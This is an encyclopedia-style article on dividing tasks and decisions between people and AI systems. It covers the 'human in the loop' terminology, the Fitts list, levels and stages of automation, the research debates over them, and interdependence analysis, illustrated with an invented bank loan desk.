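# Human-AI collaboration: frameworks for dividing work and decisions between people and machines

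## What it means to have a human in the loop

Human-AI collaboration is the sharing of a task or decision between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have worked on it under various names since the mid-twentieth century, when nobody would have called most of the machines intelligent. The practical problem has changed little. Once a machine can do part of a job, someone has to decide which part it does and what role people have. The most common answer is to keep "a human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites more than forty government policies that require human involvement in, or oversight of, algorithmic decisions. But people use the phrase for quite different arrangements, so it is less clear what it requires.

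### A decision as a loop

A recurring decision forms a loop. Someone takes in information, weighs it, makes a choice and acts on it, and the result becomes part of the information for the next round. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, call these four steps acquisition, analysis, decision and action, and treat each as something a designer can automate separately. Military planners have their own version (observe, orient, decide, act). Air & Space Forces Magazine uses it to explain that the US Air Force wanted drones that need little human input because they would complete the loop faster.

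Take an invented example, a desk in a bank that decides on personal loans. At first a clerk does everything by hand. She reads an applicant's payslips and debts, judges how likely the applicant is to repay, decides, and pays out the money or sends a refusal. Over the following months some borrowers default, and she grows warier of applications that look like theirs. (She never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid, so her feedback is lopsided.)

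The bank then buys software that estimates, from the same papers, each applicant's chance of default. It can set up the desk in four new ways:

- The clerk reads the estimate as advice and makes the decision herself.
- The software makes the decision, but nothing leaves the desk until the clerk approves it.
- The software makes the decision and sends it, while the clerk watches the outgoing decisions and may stop any that look wrong.
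- The software decides, pays and refuses, and there is no clerk.

Suppose the clerk leaves and does not come back. If she was working by hand, with advice or as an approver, applications pile up unanswered. In each of these roles she was a *human in the loop*, because a decision does not take effect until a person has acted on it. If her job was to stop bad decisions, loans and refusals keep going out. She was a *human on the loop*, who watches and can step in while the machine acts by itself. At the desk with no clerk, nothing changes. The human is *out of the loop* there, since no person sees or can stop the individual decision.

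The test also settles a borderline case, in which the software holds each decision for ten minutes and then sends it unless the clerk objects. She has a chance to act beforehand, but the decision goes through if she does nothing, so she is on the loop. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop differently, as anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, which includes a clerk who can only stop decisions. That definition suits a survey of laws that target such people, but it hides whether loans stop or go out unchecked when the clerk is absent.

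### Three origins of the phrase

Some of the confusion about the phrase "human in the loop" comes from its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the loop is a different thing in each.

In control engineering, the root of the aviation usage, it is a circuit. A controller compares the state someone has commanded with the state the vehicle is in, and uses the difference, the error, to drive the controls until the error shrinks. Bekey (1969), in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, took as examples the steering of a car and the manual control of a spacecraft's attitude. A person in such a loop is a component, and engineers wrote equations for that component. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a NASA contractor's report whose volume title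 is "Man in the Loop", gives a formula for how a pilot responds to an error that varies at frequency ω:

Y(jω) = K · e^(−jωτ) · (1 + jωL) / [(1 + jωG)(1 + jωN)]

Here j is the square root of minus one, K is how strongly the pilot reacts, and τ is the reaction delay, normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. N is the lag of nerves and muscles, which engineers commonly set at 0.1 seconds. L and G are time constants that the pilot unconsciously adjusts to anticipate the error or to smooth the response. The formula covers only the regular part of the pilot's behaviour; Smith treats the rest as a "remnant", a kind of noise.

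Smith also saw that the pilot could be either inside the circuit, with complete manual control, or beside a system that could fly by itself but that the pilot could monitor, interrupt or command. Forty years later, people would have called the second arrangement "on the loop".

*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) cites an early use of the phrase "out of the loop" in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. The paper's own definitions, written for drivers, depend on whether the driver is physically controlling the car and whether the driver is monitoring the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even while steering. These definitions describe a person's state, which can change from minute to minute, whereas the loan-desk definitions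 describe how somebody has arranged the work. A clerk who presses "approve" without paying attention is therefore in the loop by the loan-desk definitions but out of it by Merat and colleagues' definitions.

In weapons policy, the loop is the decision to use force. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. They would keep the authority and the ability to override, according to Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009). Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban, sorted robotic weapons into three classes. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and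 delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without human input.

Official terms did not match these classes. A follow-up briefing, Human Rights Watch (2013), compared the classes with a US Defense Department directive and found that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covered weapons both with and without a supervisor. In July 2026, there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

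In machine learning, the loop is the process of improving the model. People label examples, correct outputs or give feedback, developers train the model on this data, and people then correct the new model's outputs. Someone can take part in this loop without playing any role in the decisions the system makes in use. A company that advertises "human-in-the-loop AI" may therefore mean that a person approves each action or only that people once labeled the data, and a customer could wrongly assume the first.

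### Three hard cases

A clerk who approves 500 decisions an hour has 7.2 seconds for each, too little to read a payslip. Crootof and colleagues would still count her as a human in the loop. Their definition deliberately does not require the person to be effective, because the law regularly puts people in the loop without making sure that they can do the job. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, classed weapons with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" where supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported this concern about ineffective supervision from a hearing in Washington that September.

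Both sides have a point, but the plainer definition is more useful. The clerk is in the loop because no loan goes out until she presses the button, whether or not she does any good there. If "in the loop" also meant "effective", we couldn't use the term to describe the most common failure, in which a bank puts a person in the loop and gains nothing by it.

A manager who sets the threshold once a year is harder to classify. He sets the software to refuse anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8 per cent. He sees no applications, yet lowering the threshold to 6 per cent would turn thousands of loans into refusals. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) records the term "human in command" for people who determine how a system works at a high level.

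The difficulty goes away once someone specifies which loop they mean. In Crootof and colleagues' example of a lift, no human has been in the loop for moving the car to the requested floor since the operators left, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Merat and colleagues likewise describe driving as nested loops, with steering corrections over fractions of a second, manoeuvres over seconds or minutes, and route choice over minutes or hours. The manager is out of the loop for each loan but in the loop for the lending policy, which does not change until he acts. A bank that cited him as proof of human review of an individual refusal would be mistaking his control over the policy for a review of that loan.

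The worker who labelled the training data was also in the loop, in the machine-learning sense. Years ago she marked old loan files as sound or unsound, and the software learned from her marks, so her judgement still affects every estimate. Crootof and colleagues argue that people like her count, because humans design the system, select its data and pose the question it answers, so "it's humans all the way down". They are right to correct regulators who look only at the last person to handle a file. But if the phrase were defined this broadly, every loop would have a human in it, and the phrase would no longer distinguish one arrangement from another. For the applicant waiting today, the labeller is out of the loop because she cannot see the application or stop the refusal.

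### Place, power and knowledge

These cases differ because "in the loop" can refer to three separate things that a person may have. A *place* is a point in the process where the decision waits for her or proceeds while she watches. *Power* is the ability to change the outcome from there. *Knowledge* is whatever she needs to use that power well: the facts of the case, some idea of where the machine goes wrong, and the skill to judge. Smith identified most of this in 1967, when he wrote that a pilot in command needs adequate information to exercise judgement and adequate means to interrupt or alter any automatic function.

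| Person | Place in the individual loan | Power over the outcome | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk who approves 500 an hour | Yes | Yes, on paper | Almost none of the case |
| Clerk who reads every file but cannot reverse a refusal | Yes | None over refusals | Good |
| Manager who sets the threshold | No | Large, over all loans at once | Of totals, not of applicants |
| Worker who labelled the data | No | Diffuse and in the past | Of old cases only |

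Chiodo and colleagues offer a strict test of whether the person in the loop has power. They model the machine as a program that consults an outside source, here a person, and call a consultation "real" only if the person's answer can lead to more than one final output. Halting the machine does not count as an output. If no consultation is real, they call the arrangement "trivial monitoring". Their example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to take or ignore. If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, the driver's choice is the output, and they call this an "endpoint action".

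The test separates bank desks that look identical. At one, the clerk can press "reject" to cancel the software's decision, but this leaves the applicant with no answer. At another, she can turn a refusal into a loan or change the sum. Both desks have a human in the loop, but only the second gives her a say in what the decision will be. She has less power than at either desk if she can only type her reasons into a box that the software never reads. Still, the power only to stop an action is useful when acting at all would cause the harm, as with a weapon.

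The power to intervene also depends on having enough time. Someone who receives control two seconds before a crash can do little, even with a place in the loop and working controls. Smith reported that a pilot may need 15 to 30 seconds to adapt to a system whose behaviour has changed. He thought this delay could be catastrophic in an emergency, so he wanted the pilot to monitor actively throughout the flight.

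Knowledge is the easiest of the three to leave out, because it does not show on a diagram of the process. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop helps only if that human "can independently see into the loop". How much that person needs to know depends on why they are there. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that regulators might have in mind, including correcting errors, carrying accountability, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and adding friction to slow a process down. A clerk who is there to catch wrongful refusals of credit, for example, needs to know much more about credit than one who is there to slow the process down.

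### Automation, decision support and collaboration

How work passes between person and machine is a separate question from where the person stands in relation to the loop. Hornbæk and colleagues adopt a broad definition of *automation* as a device or system doing all or part of a function that a person did or could do. By that definition, the bank has automated something as soon as the software estimates a risk. Designers often grade how much of the decision the machine has taken over, most famously on a ten-level scale.

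*Decision support* is the narrower case in which a system informs, advises or criticises while a person makes the decision. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call this "augmentation" in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*. Other researchers use that word only when a person measurably does better with AI than alone. A system can fit the first meaning without the second, because advice often doesn't improve decisions.

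In *collaboration*, according to Irons and colleagues, information flows in both directions and each round builds on the one before, so that person and machine both adapt what they do. At the loan desk, the clerk might enter that an applicant earns most of her income in four summer months. The software recalculates, prompts her for last year's tax return and proposes repayments that follow the season. The clerk finds the term too long, and they start another round. Recalculating three times from the same figures would be repeated support rather than collaboration, because no round would build on the one before.

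Chiodo and colleagues call this kind of exchange "involved interaction", with several real consultations and no limit fixed in advance. They argue that it has the greatest potential for safety because the person can bring in values and catch faults before the final output. It also makes the process less predictable, since each answer adds another path the process could take. The argument is theoretical and concerns what a person's input could achieve. It does not show that tired people answering many questions will do better than people answering one.

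The two sets of terms can therefore occur in any combination. The approval desk automates the choice and keeps a human in the loop. A clerk and a program might collaborate on a lending policy, which the program then applies with nobody watching.

These distinctions developed over some seventy years, usually in response to problems with an earlier idea. In the 1950s designers listed what people and machines each do better and divided the work accordingly. The lists assigned each task wholly to one or the other, but by 1978 engineers had a scale for the steps between. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to step in. Builders of expert systems found that professionals did not want a verdict from a machine, so they turned to tools that criticise and advise. By the late 1990s designers were arguing over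 whether software should take the initiative at all. As machine advice became common, researchers began to measure when people follow it, whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone, and which cases should go to which of them. Most recently, researchers have returned to the role of the supervisor, who now watches AI agents carry out long tasks with little direction between steps, and whose duties legislators have started to write down.

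## Dividing work by who does it better

*Function allocation* means deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. Engineers have often automated whatever they could and left people the rest. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) took a more principled approach in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, listing what people and machines each do better. Researchers still call this the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

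### What the 1951 report asked

Ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, wrote the report for the US Air Navigation Development Board, which wanted a research programme to go with its plans for air traffic control. They thought any decision to build equipment came down to the question "What should men do and what should machines do?" They sketched four possible systems, from full automation to one in which controllers still made most decisions, with help from better displays and computers. Then they compared people with the machines of the day.

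| Function | Better in 1951 | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | You know your own car from any angle, clean or dusty |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | A machine tries only the solutions its designer planned |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | People | Machine memories were poor at selective long-term storage |
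| Reasoning inductively | People | Nobody had built a machine that drew new principles from data |
| Exercising judgment | People | A controller can draw on similar cases in a new emergency |
| Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Machines | Disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start correcting by instruments |
| Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Machines make fewer errors and do not get bored |
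| Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Machines | People struggle to clear their memory for the next task |
| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Machines | A computer can work through every deduction from given postulates |
| Doing many different things at once | Machines | A person can attend to only one demanding problem at a time |

Fitts and colleagues admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion, and that they could not foresee what machines would later do. They also wanted designers to consider training, maintenance and cost. But their list suggests a simple rule of giving each function to whichever side performs it better. This rule assumes that the work divides into separate tasks, that each side has known and stable strengths, and that a task can move from one side to the other without changing the rest of the work.

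### Objections to the premises

Peter Hancock and Stephen Scallen disputed the first premise in 1996, arguing that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the list's terms. Watching air traffic and deciding what to do in an emergency, for example, are closely connected. Fitts and colleagues themselves pointed out that a controller cannot decide intelligently without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. If a machine does the watching, the controller loses some of the understanding he needs to decide. Other tasks can be separated. A loan clerk can use the total of an applicant's debts without having added it up herself.

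The strengths of people and machines are also harder to know than a list suggests. *Automation* describes interviews with 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. To use it well, they needed to learn more about its particular strengths and limitations. They could not have learned when to distrust it from a general statement that machines are good at recognising patterns.

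Strengths also change during a shift, as people get tired or overloaded. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) describe how researchers responded with *adaptive automation*, which reassigns functions while the work is going on. In one version, software uses brain, heart and eye signals to estimate when an operator needs help, and the system then takes over part of the task. Experiments have shown some benefit, including a more even workload, but they have not settled whether the person or the system should trigger the change.

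By 1963 specialists were complaining that ten years of research had produced no adequate method for dividing functions between people and machines. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) still reported little progress half a century later. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the list but thought that people and machines are complementary, not comparable. He argued that to compare them, a designer must describe a person's work in the terms engineers use for machines. A designer who can do that exactly can build a machine to do the work, and the person becomes unnecessary.

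Fitts had made much the same point in 1962, when he argued that if we understood how a person performs a function, we should be able to build a device that performs it too. Machine learning has since removed the need for that understanding, so developers can train software to recognise faces although nobody can write down how people do it. Comparing people with machines is also more compatible with treating them as complementary than Jordan claimed. A bank can measure whether its clerk or its software predicts defaults more accurately, and still find that each catches defaults the other misses.

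In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make the harsher charge that the comparison has always used technological terms and has therefore rarely favoured people, though six of the eleven entries in Fitts's list do favour them. As evidence, they quote Fitts as writing that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself", but the line comes from a nineteenth-century mechanics textbook that Morris Viteles quoted in the 1951 foreword. Viteles went on to endorse the principle that machines should be made for people, and he passed on a reviewer's warning against relying only on a "machine" model of human behaviour.

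The most damaging objection comes from Dekker and Woods (2002), who argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, rather than simply substituting a machine for a person and leaving the rest of the work unchanged. They want designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of refining lists of what each does better.

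Hollnagel and Dekker give an example of how machines create work, from a study of anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to set up the display before each operation by plugging in the cables, labelling the channels, zeroing the sensors and calling up the right window. They came to call this display the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* objects that moving work to a machine also creates the work of making sure that the machine does it properly.

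The 1951 report itself contains an example of new equipment unintentionally reassigning the training of controllers. Fitts and colleagues found that the new flight progress boards in most control centres hid the controller's work from his assistant. The assistant could help less and learned less on the job, so the government might soon need special schools for controllers.

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014 as a scientific theory of which functions designers automate, not as a method for making the choice. They argued that the theory is simple, applies to many kinds of system and captures the main pattern, that designers automate a function when machines do it better than people. They added that engineers cannot use theories of complementarity to decide whether to automate a given function, and that many later worries, including the loss of skill, were already in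 the 1951 report.

De Winter and Dodou are right about the report, but their defence gives up much of what a designer would want from the list. A pattern in what designers automate doesn't show that they were right to automate it, and Dekker and Woods were objecting to the consequences. The pattern is also hard to refute without the list's eleven entries, because whatever designers automate next, one can say that machines must have become better at it. De Winter and Dodou conceded that some of the entries might no longer hold. Fitts called the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

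Some later methods no longer assume that either the person or the machine must be the better choice for each task. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) adopts the conclusion of a 2019 review that allocation is a search among trade-offs involving job design and trust as well as who does what.

### When the better performer should not get the task

Even if all three premises hold, giving each task to the better performer can waste time, because the rule leaves out what else each side could be doing. Fitts and colleagues saw part of the problem when they wrote that one combination of people and machines is probably the most efficient for any fixed budget. Economists say that whoever does a task better has an *absolute advantage* in it, while whoever gives up less other work to do it has a *comparative advantage*.

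Suppose the loan desk must check the applicant's papers and write a letter explaining the decision for every application. The machine does both tasks as well as the clerk and faster, but the bank has only ten minutes of machine time an hour.

| | Checking the papers | Writing the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Machine | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

If each task goes to whoever does it better, the machine does both, spending three minutes on each application and finishing a little over three an hour, while the clerk sits idle. If the clerk checks papers and the machine writes letters, they finish five an hour, and if they swap tasks, they finish ten. In the time it takes to write one letter, the machine could check two sets of papers, but the clerk could check only half a set. She should therefore write the letters, although the machine writes them three times as fast.

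The gain depends on a quick handover. If the clerk has to spend six more minutes reading the machine's findings before each letter, she writes only five an hour. The machine can use its spare minutes to complete one or two more applications by itself, but the total still falls from ten to fewer than seven. Few experiments have yet divided subtasks between people and AI in advance, so there is little evidence on how often handover time cancels the gain.

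Suppose machine time becomes plentiful, with ten applications arriving each hour and the machine able to handle them all in 30 minutes. The clerk still has a comparative advantage in letters, but writing all ten saves the bank only 20 minutes of machine time. That saving is worth £20 at £1 a minute, which might cover her wage, but only £1 at 5p a minute. Comparative advantage shows which task she should do if she works at the desk, but it doesn't guarantee that the bank gains by employing her.

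The bank might keep her to check the machine's letters instead. Suppose she costs £20 an hour and takes three minutes per letter, two letters in every hundred contain a serious error, and she catches half of these. A hundred checks then cost £100 and prevent one error, so checking is worthwhile if an error costs the bank more than £100. If the machine improves to two errors in a thousand letters, catching each error costs £1,000. If she also spoils one sound letter for every bad one she corrects, the bank pays for her checks without reducing the number of bad letters.

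*Automation* lists allocating work by economic efficiency as a strategy, alongside automating everything possible and choosing the most capable performer. The chapter describes this strategy as attractive but risky because it requires accurate modelling. At the loan desk, the most efficient allocation depends on the price of machine time and how often the machine and the clerk make mistakes, and the bank may not know any of these well.

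### The eleven entries in 2026

Machines have overtaken people on most of the entries that favoured people in 1951. They now detect fainter signals mainly because sensors have improved. Light detectors can count single photons, and the best microphones register sounds too quiet for people to hear. Machine learning has improved how well machines perceive patterns, and software now matches or beats people at many well-defined tasks, such as comparing faces, although it can still fail on images unlike those it learned from.

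Inductive reasoning was the clearest human strength in 1951, but machine learning is also a form of induction, since it derives general patterns from many examples. AI systems now also find and prove new mathematical results. To illustrate human flexibility, Fitts and colleagues invited the reader to think of all the ways they could have written the same paragraph. A language model can produce hundreds of versions in minutes. AI agents also revise their plans when a step fails, whereas earlier machines were limited to a fixed set of solutions that a designer had built in.

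People and language models each have advantages in memory. A model learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it sometimes states an invented fact as fluently as a real one. It also doesn't learn what nobody wrote down, such as a clerk's recollection that a local employer always pays late in August.

The entries that favoured machines still describe conventional software well, but they fit language models less neatly:

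- **Speed and force.** An autopilot reacts in a fraction of a second. A large model may take longer to answer than the disoriented pilots took to respond, so aircraft still rely on conventional control software for stability.
- **Routine work.** Conventional software can repeat a procedure identically a million times, whereas a language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions.
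- **Brief storage and complete erasure.** A computer can clear its working memory at once. Developers have no dependable way to remove a single fact completely from what a model learned in training.
- **Deduction and calculation.** Language models can slip in long calculations written out in words. They do better when they hand the arithmetic to an ordinary program.
- **Many things at once.** A company can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, while each person still attends to one hard problem at a time.

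A designer in 2026 therefore has to specify whether "machine" means a model or conventional software. She can also combine them, using a model to interpret a request and conventional software to carry out the parts that must be exact. Together they cover nearly the whole list.

Judgment is the hardest entry to assign to people or machines. Fitts and colleagues meant the ability to draw on experiences similar but not identical to the present case. AI systems do this routinely, but it is hard to score who does it better when experts disagree about the right answer. A bank may also want a named person to decide a disputed loan, even if the software would judge it at least as well, because that person can answer to the applicant for the decision.

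## Levels and stages of automation

The lists of the 1950s gave each task to either a person or a machine. By the 1970s, engineers were building remotely controlled machinery in which a computer could make part of a decision and leave the rest to an operator, but they had no good way to describe the different ways of sharing a decision. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a scale of ten *levels of automation*, each specifying how much of a decision the machine makes and how much say the person keeps.

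### Ten levels for an underwater arm

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote their report on undersea teleoperators under a US Navy contract. A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm that a person controls from a distance. Murky water hides what the arm is doing and a slow link delays commands, so an operator on the surface struggles to steer every joint by hand. But nobody in 1978 could build a robot that worked on the seabed alone. The compromise was *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals for an automated process, monitors it and intervenes when needed. The laboratory was developing an arm at about that time that let an operator record the movements for unscrewing a nut. The computer then repeated them, pulling after each turn, until the resistance dropped and the nut was free.

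The table paraphrases the ten levels as restated in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The 1978 wording differs slightly. For example, at its first level, the person makes the whole decision but may have the computer carry it out.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and carries it out |
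| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses one |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time | May veto it before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
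| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Learns of it by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges that it should | May or may not learn of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The person's role changes abruptly at a few points on the scale, even though the levels are numbered in equal steps. At levels 2 to 4, a loan clerk decides what to do, whether the software shows her twenty possible loans or recommends one. At level 5, she only has to approve the software's choice, which she can do without considering any alternative. At level 6, a loan goes out unless she objects in time, as in the earlier example with the ten-minute wait. From level 7 upwards, she hears about decisions only after the software has carried them out, if at all.

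The biggest change is therefore between levels 5 and 6, where she goes from being in the loop, approving each action, to being on the loop, only able to intervene. Level 7 is harder to place because the software reports to her after it has acted. She can still reverse a refusal, but if the software has paid out £10,000, the report may come too late.

At levels 7, 8 and 9 the software has the same power over the loan, and only what the clerk finds out differs. The scale therefore measures the clerk's say in the decision up to level 6, and after that mostly how well informed she is. A bank could easily set these two things separately, giving a clerk full reports and no say, or a veto and poor information. The level numbers are also unsuitable for arithmetic. A desk that handles half its loans at level 2 and half at level 10 averages level 6, but it works very differently from a desk that handles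 them all at level 6.

### Four stages instead of one

The ten levels also leave out most of the work that comes before a decision, so Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. In acquisition, a system at a low level might move a sensor to where the operator wants it. At a higher level it might highlight the important data, and at a still higher level it might hide the rest. In analysis, it might project a trend at a low level and combine many variables into a single figure at a higher one.

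Two designs for the loan desk are both at level 5, because in each the software proposes a loan or a refusal and carries it out if the clerk approves.

| Stage | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the software collects payslips and bank records and shows a summary | Low: the clerk requests the papers and reads them |
| Analysing it | High: the software estimates the chance of default | Low: the clerk works out reliable income and total debt, and enters both |
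| Choosing | Middle: the software proposes one decision | Middle: the software proposes one decision |
| Acting | High: after approval, the software pays or sends the refusal | High: after approval, the software pays or sends the refusal |

Suppose an applicant has altered a payslip. The clerk in design B has the document and may notice that the typeface changes halfway down. The clerk in design A sees a monthly income of £3,100 and has no reason to doubt it unless the software flags a problem. Design A is much faster and avoids the mistakes a tired clerk might make when adding up debts. Both clerks have the same place in the loop and the same power over the outcome, but the clerk in design B knows far more about the case.

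### Choosing a level

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Because automation changes what people do, they made its effects on people the first test. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the system's work into the four stages and pick a provisional level for each.
2. Predict what that level will do to the people involved: their workload, their awareness of the situation, how carefully they will check the machine, and whether they will keep their skills. Change the level if the effects are bad.
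3. Apply secondary criteria to what remains, chiefly how reliable the automation is and what a wrong decision or action would cost.
4. Go round again, because a change at one stage can alter the effects at another.

A bank that put design A through this procedure would probably keep the software that fetches documents, since it saves typing, but would show the clerk the payslip itself next to the summary. It might also keep the estimate of default if it had proved accurate. At the choosing stage, it could treat small and large loans differently. A mistake on a £500 loan costs little, so the software might approve such loans by itself. For a £50,000 loan, the bank might want the software to present the case for and against, and the clerk to choose. At the acting stage, a one-day delay on large payments would give the bank time to catch a mistake.

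Parasuraman and colleagues gave no formula for weighing a lighter workload against a poorer understanding of the case, so two sensible designers can follow the steps and arrive at different designs. The second step matters most, and it requires someone to predict how a given level of automation will affect people.

### Can a level predict how people will perform?

Wickens and other researchers combined stage and level into a *degree of automation*, which is higher when the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their earlier analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and had less to do while the automation worked, but they lost awareness of the situation and did worse when the automation failed.

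Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent about twenty years on simulator studies of process control, doubted that this held outside the laboratory. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had any participants who were not students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect on it.

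Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the degree-of-automation trade-off model with data from licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system with one manual setting and three increasingly automated ones. Situation awareness increased with automation, although the model predicted that it would decrease. Workload and the crews' handling of failures did not change.

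Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. Their model concerned what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the study, a valve in the plant stuck while the procedure system went on working, and a working assistant should help with a stuck valve. They also objected that the measure of awareness recorded only whether operators knew which readings mattered. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. The study had no measure of routine performance and perhaps too few crews to detect a real difference, and the crews' own ratings of their difficulties fit the model. In their response, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion.

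Wickens and colleagues are right about the valve, so the experiment cannot refute the prediction about failing automation. It still gives a designer little reason to rely on the other predictions. If more automation reliably reduced workload, the experiment might have shown some sign of it across four settings. However, Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that in railway signalling, a complex control task, workload fell as automation rose, in both normal and disrupted periods. Because the prediction held in one control room but not in another, a designer would have to test it in her own.

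Another study by Jamieson and Skraaning, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), raises a more basic problem. In 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had devised six realistic plant scenarios and classified them as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning checked this classification against technical records, measuring how many automatic devices had been active, for how long, and how often operators had taken over by hand. They combined these measures in several ways but could not reproduce the experts' judgement, and almost any classification was possible depending on the formula.

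A defender of the four-stage model could fairly answer that a level applies to one function, whereas a plant scenario involves dozens. But rating every function separately produces dozens of profiles, which leaves the designer without a simple number to base predictions on. Jamieson and Skraaning had warned that ever finer scales would end up describing individual systems one at a time.

Some practitioners had already given up on levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group's finding that several airlines had written policies around a simple hierarchy of levels and later dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations don't fit a single ranking. In 2014 a software architect at the oil-services company Schlumberger asked a workshop on automated drilling whether anyone found levels useful, and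 nobody said yes. Carmakers, by contrast, took up levels. The engineering body SAE adopted six levels of driving automation, from none to full, although its scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking, which can take over the brakes when a crash is imminent.

David Kaber's critical review set off much of this debate, but he wanted to keep levels and refine them, partly because they are convenient and partly because researchers had nothing better to offer designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, likewise argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could resolve some of the doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the lack of a replacement was a poor reason to keep using a theory that predicts badly, especially where safety is at stake.

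Their argument is stronger when it comes to prediction, but people also use levels to tell each other what they are building. *Designing by Degree* extends an eight-level scale from NASA for an uncrewed naval vessel, giving each level a descriptive name and marking whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. Domain experts then evaluated three patterns of delegation, one of which used different levels at different stages of the decision. An admiral and a programmer can use such a scale to discover that they had different designs in mind, even if they don't know how workload varies with level.

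### Mapping who depends on whom

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich objected instead that a level records who does the work but not how people and machines working on the same job depend on each other. Two systems at the same level can differ completely in this respect. At level 5, the clerk approves or refuses, but the level doesn't show whether she can see why the software proposed a refusal, or whether the software can use anything she tells it.

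Their alternative, *interdependence analysis*, starts with a table in which the designer breaks a job into tasks and lists the capacities each task needs. For each capacity, she considers first the person and then the machine doing the work, with the other helping. She rates whoever does the work on a four-step scale: able to do it all reliably, able to do it all but not reliably, able to contribute but in need of help, or unable. She rates the helper separately, by whether its help would make the work more efficient, would make it more reliable, is indispensable, or is impossible.

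Here is one row for the loan desk:

| Capacity needed | If the software does it | Help from the clerk | If the clerk does it | Help from the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling seasonal income from unstable income | Can do it all, but not reliably | More reliable: she can ask what work the applicant does | Can do it all reliably | More efficient: it can set out two years of deposits by month |

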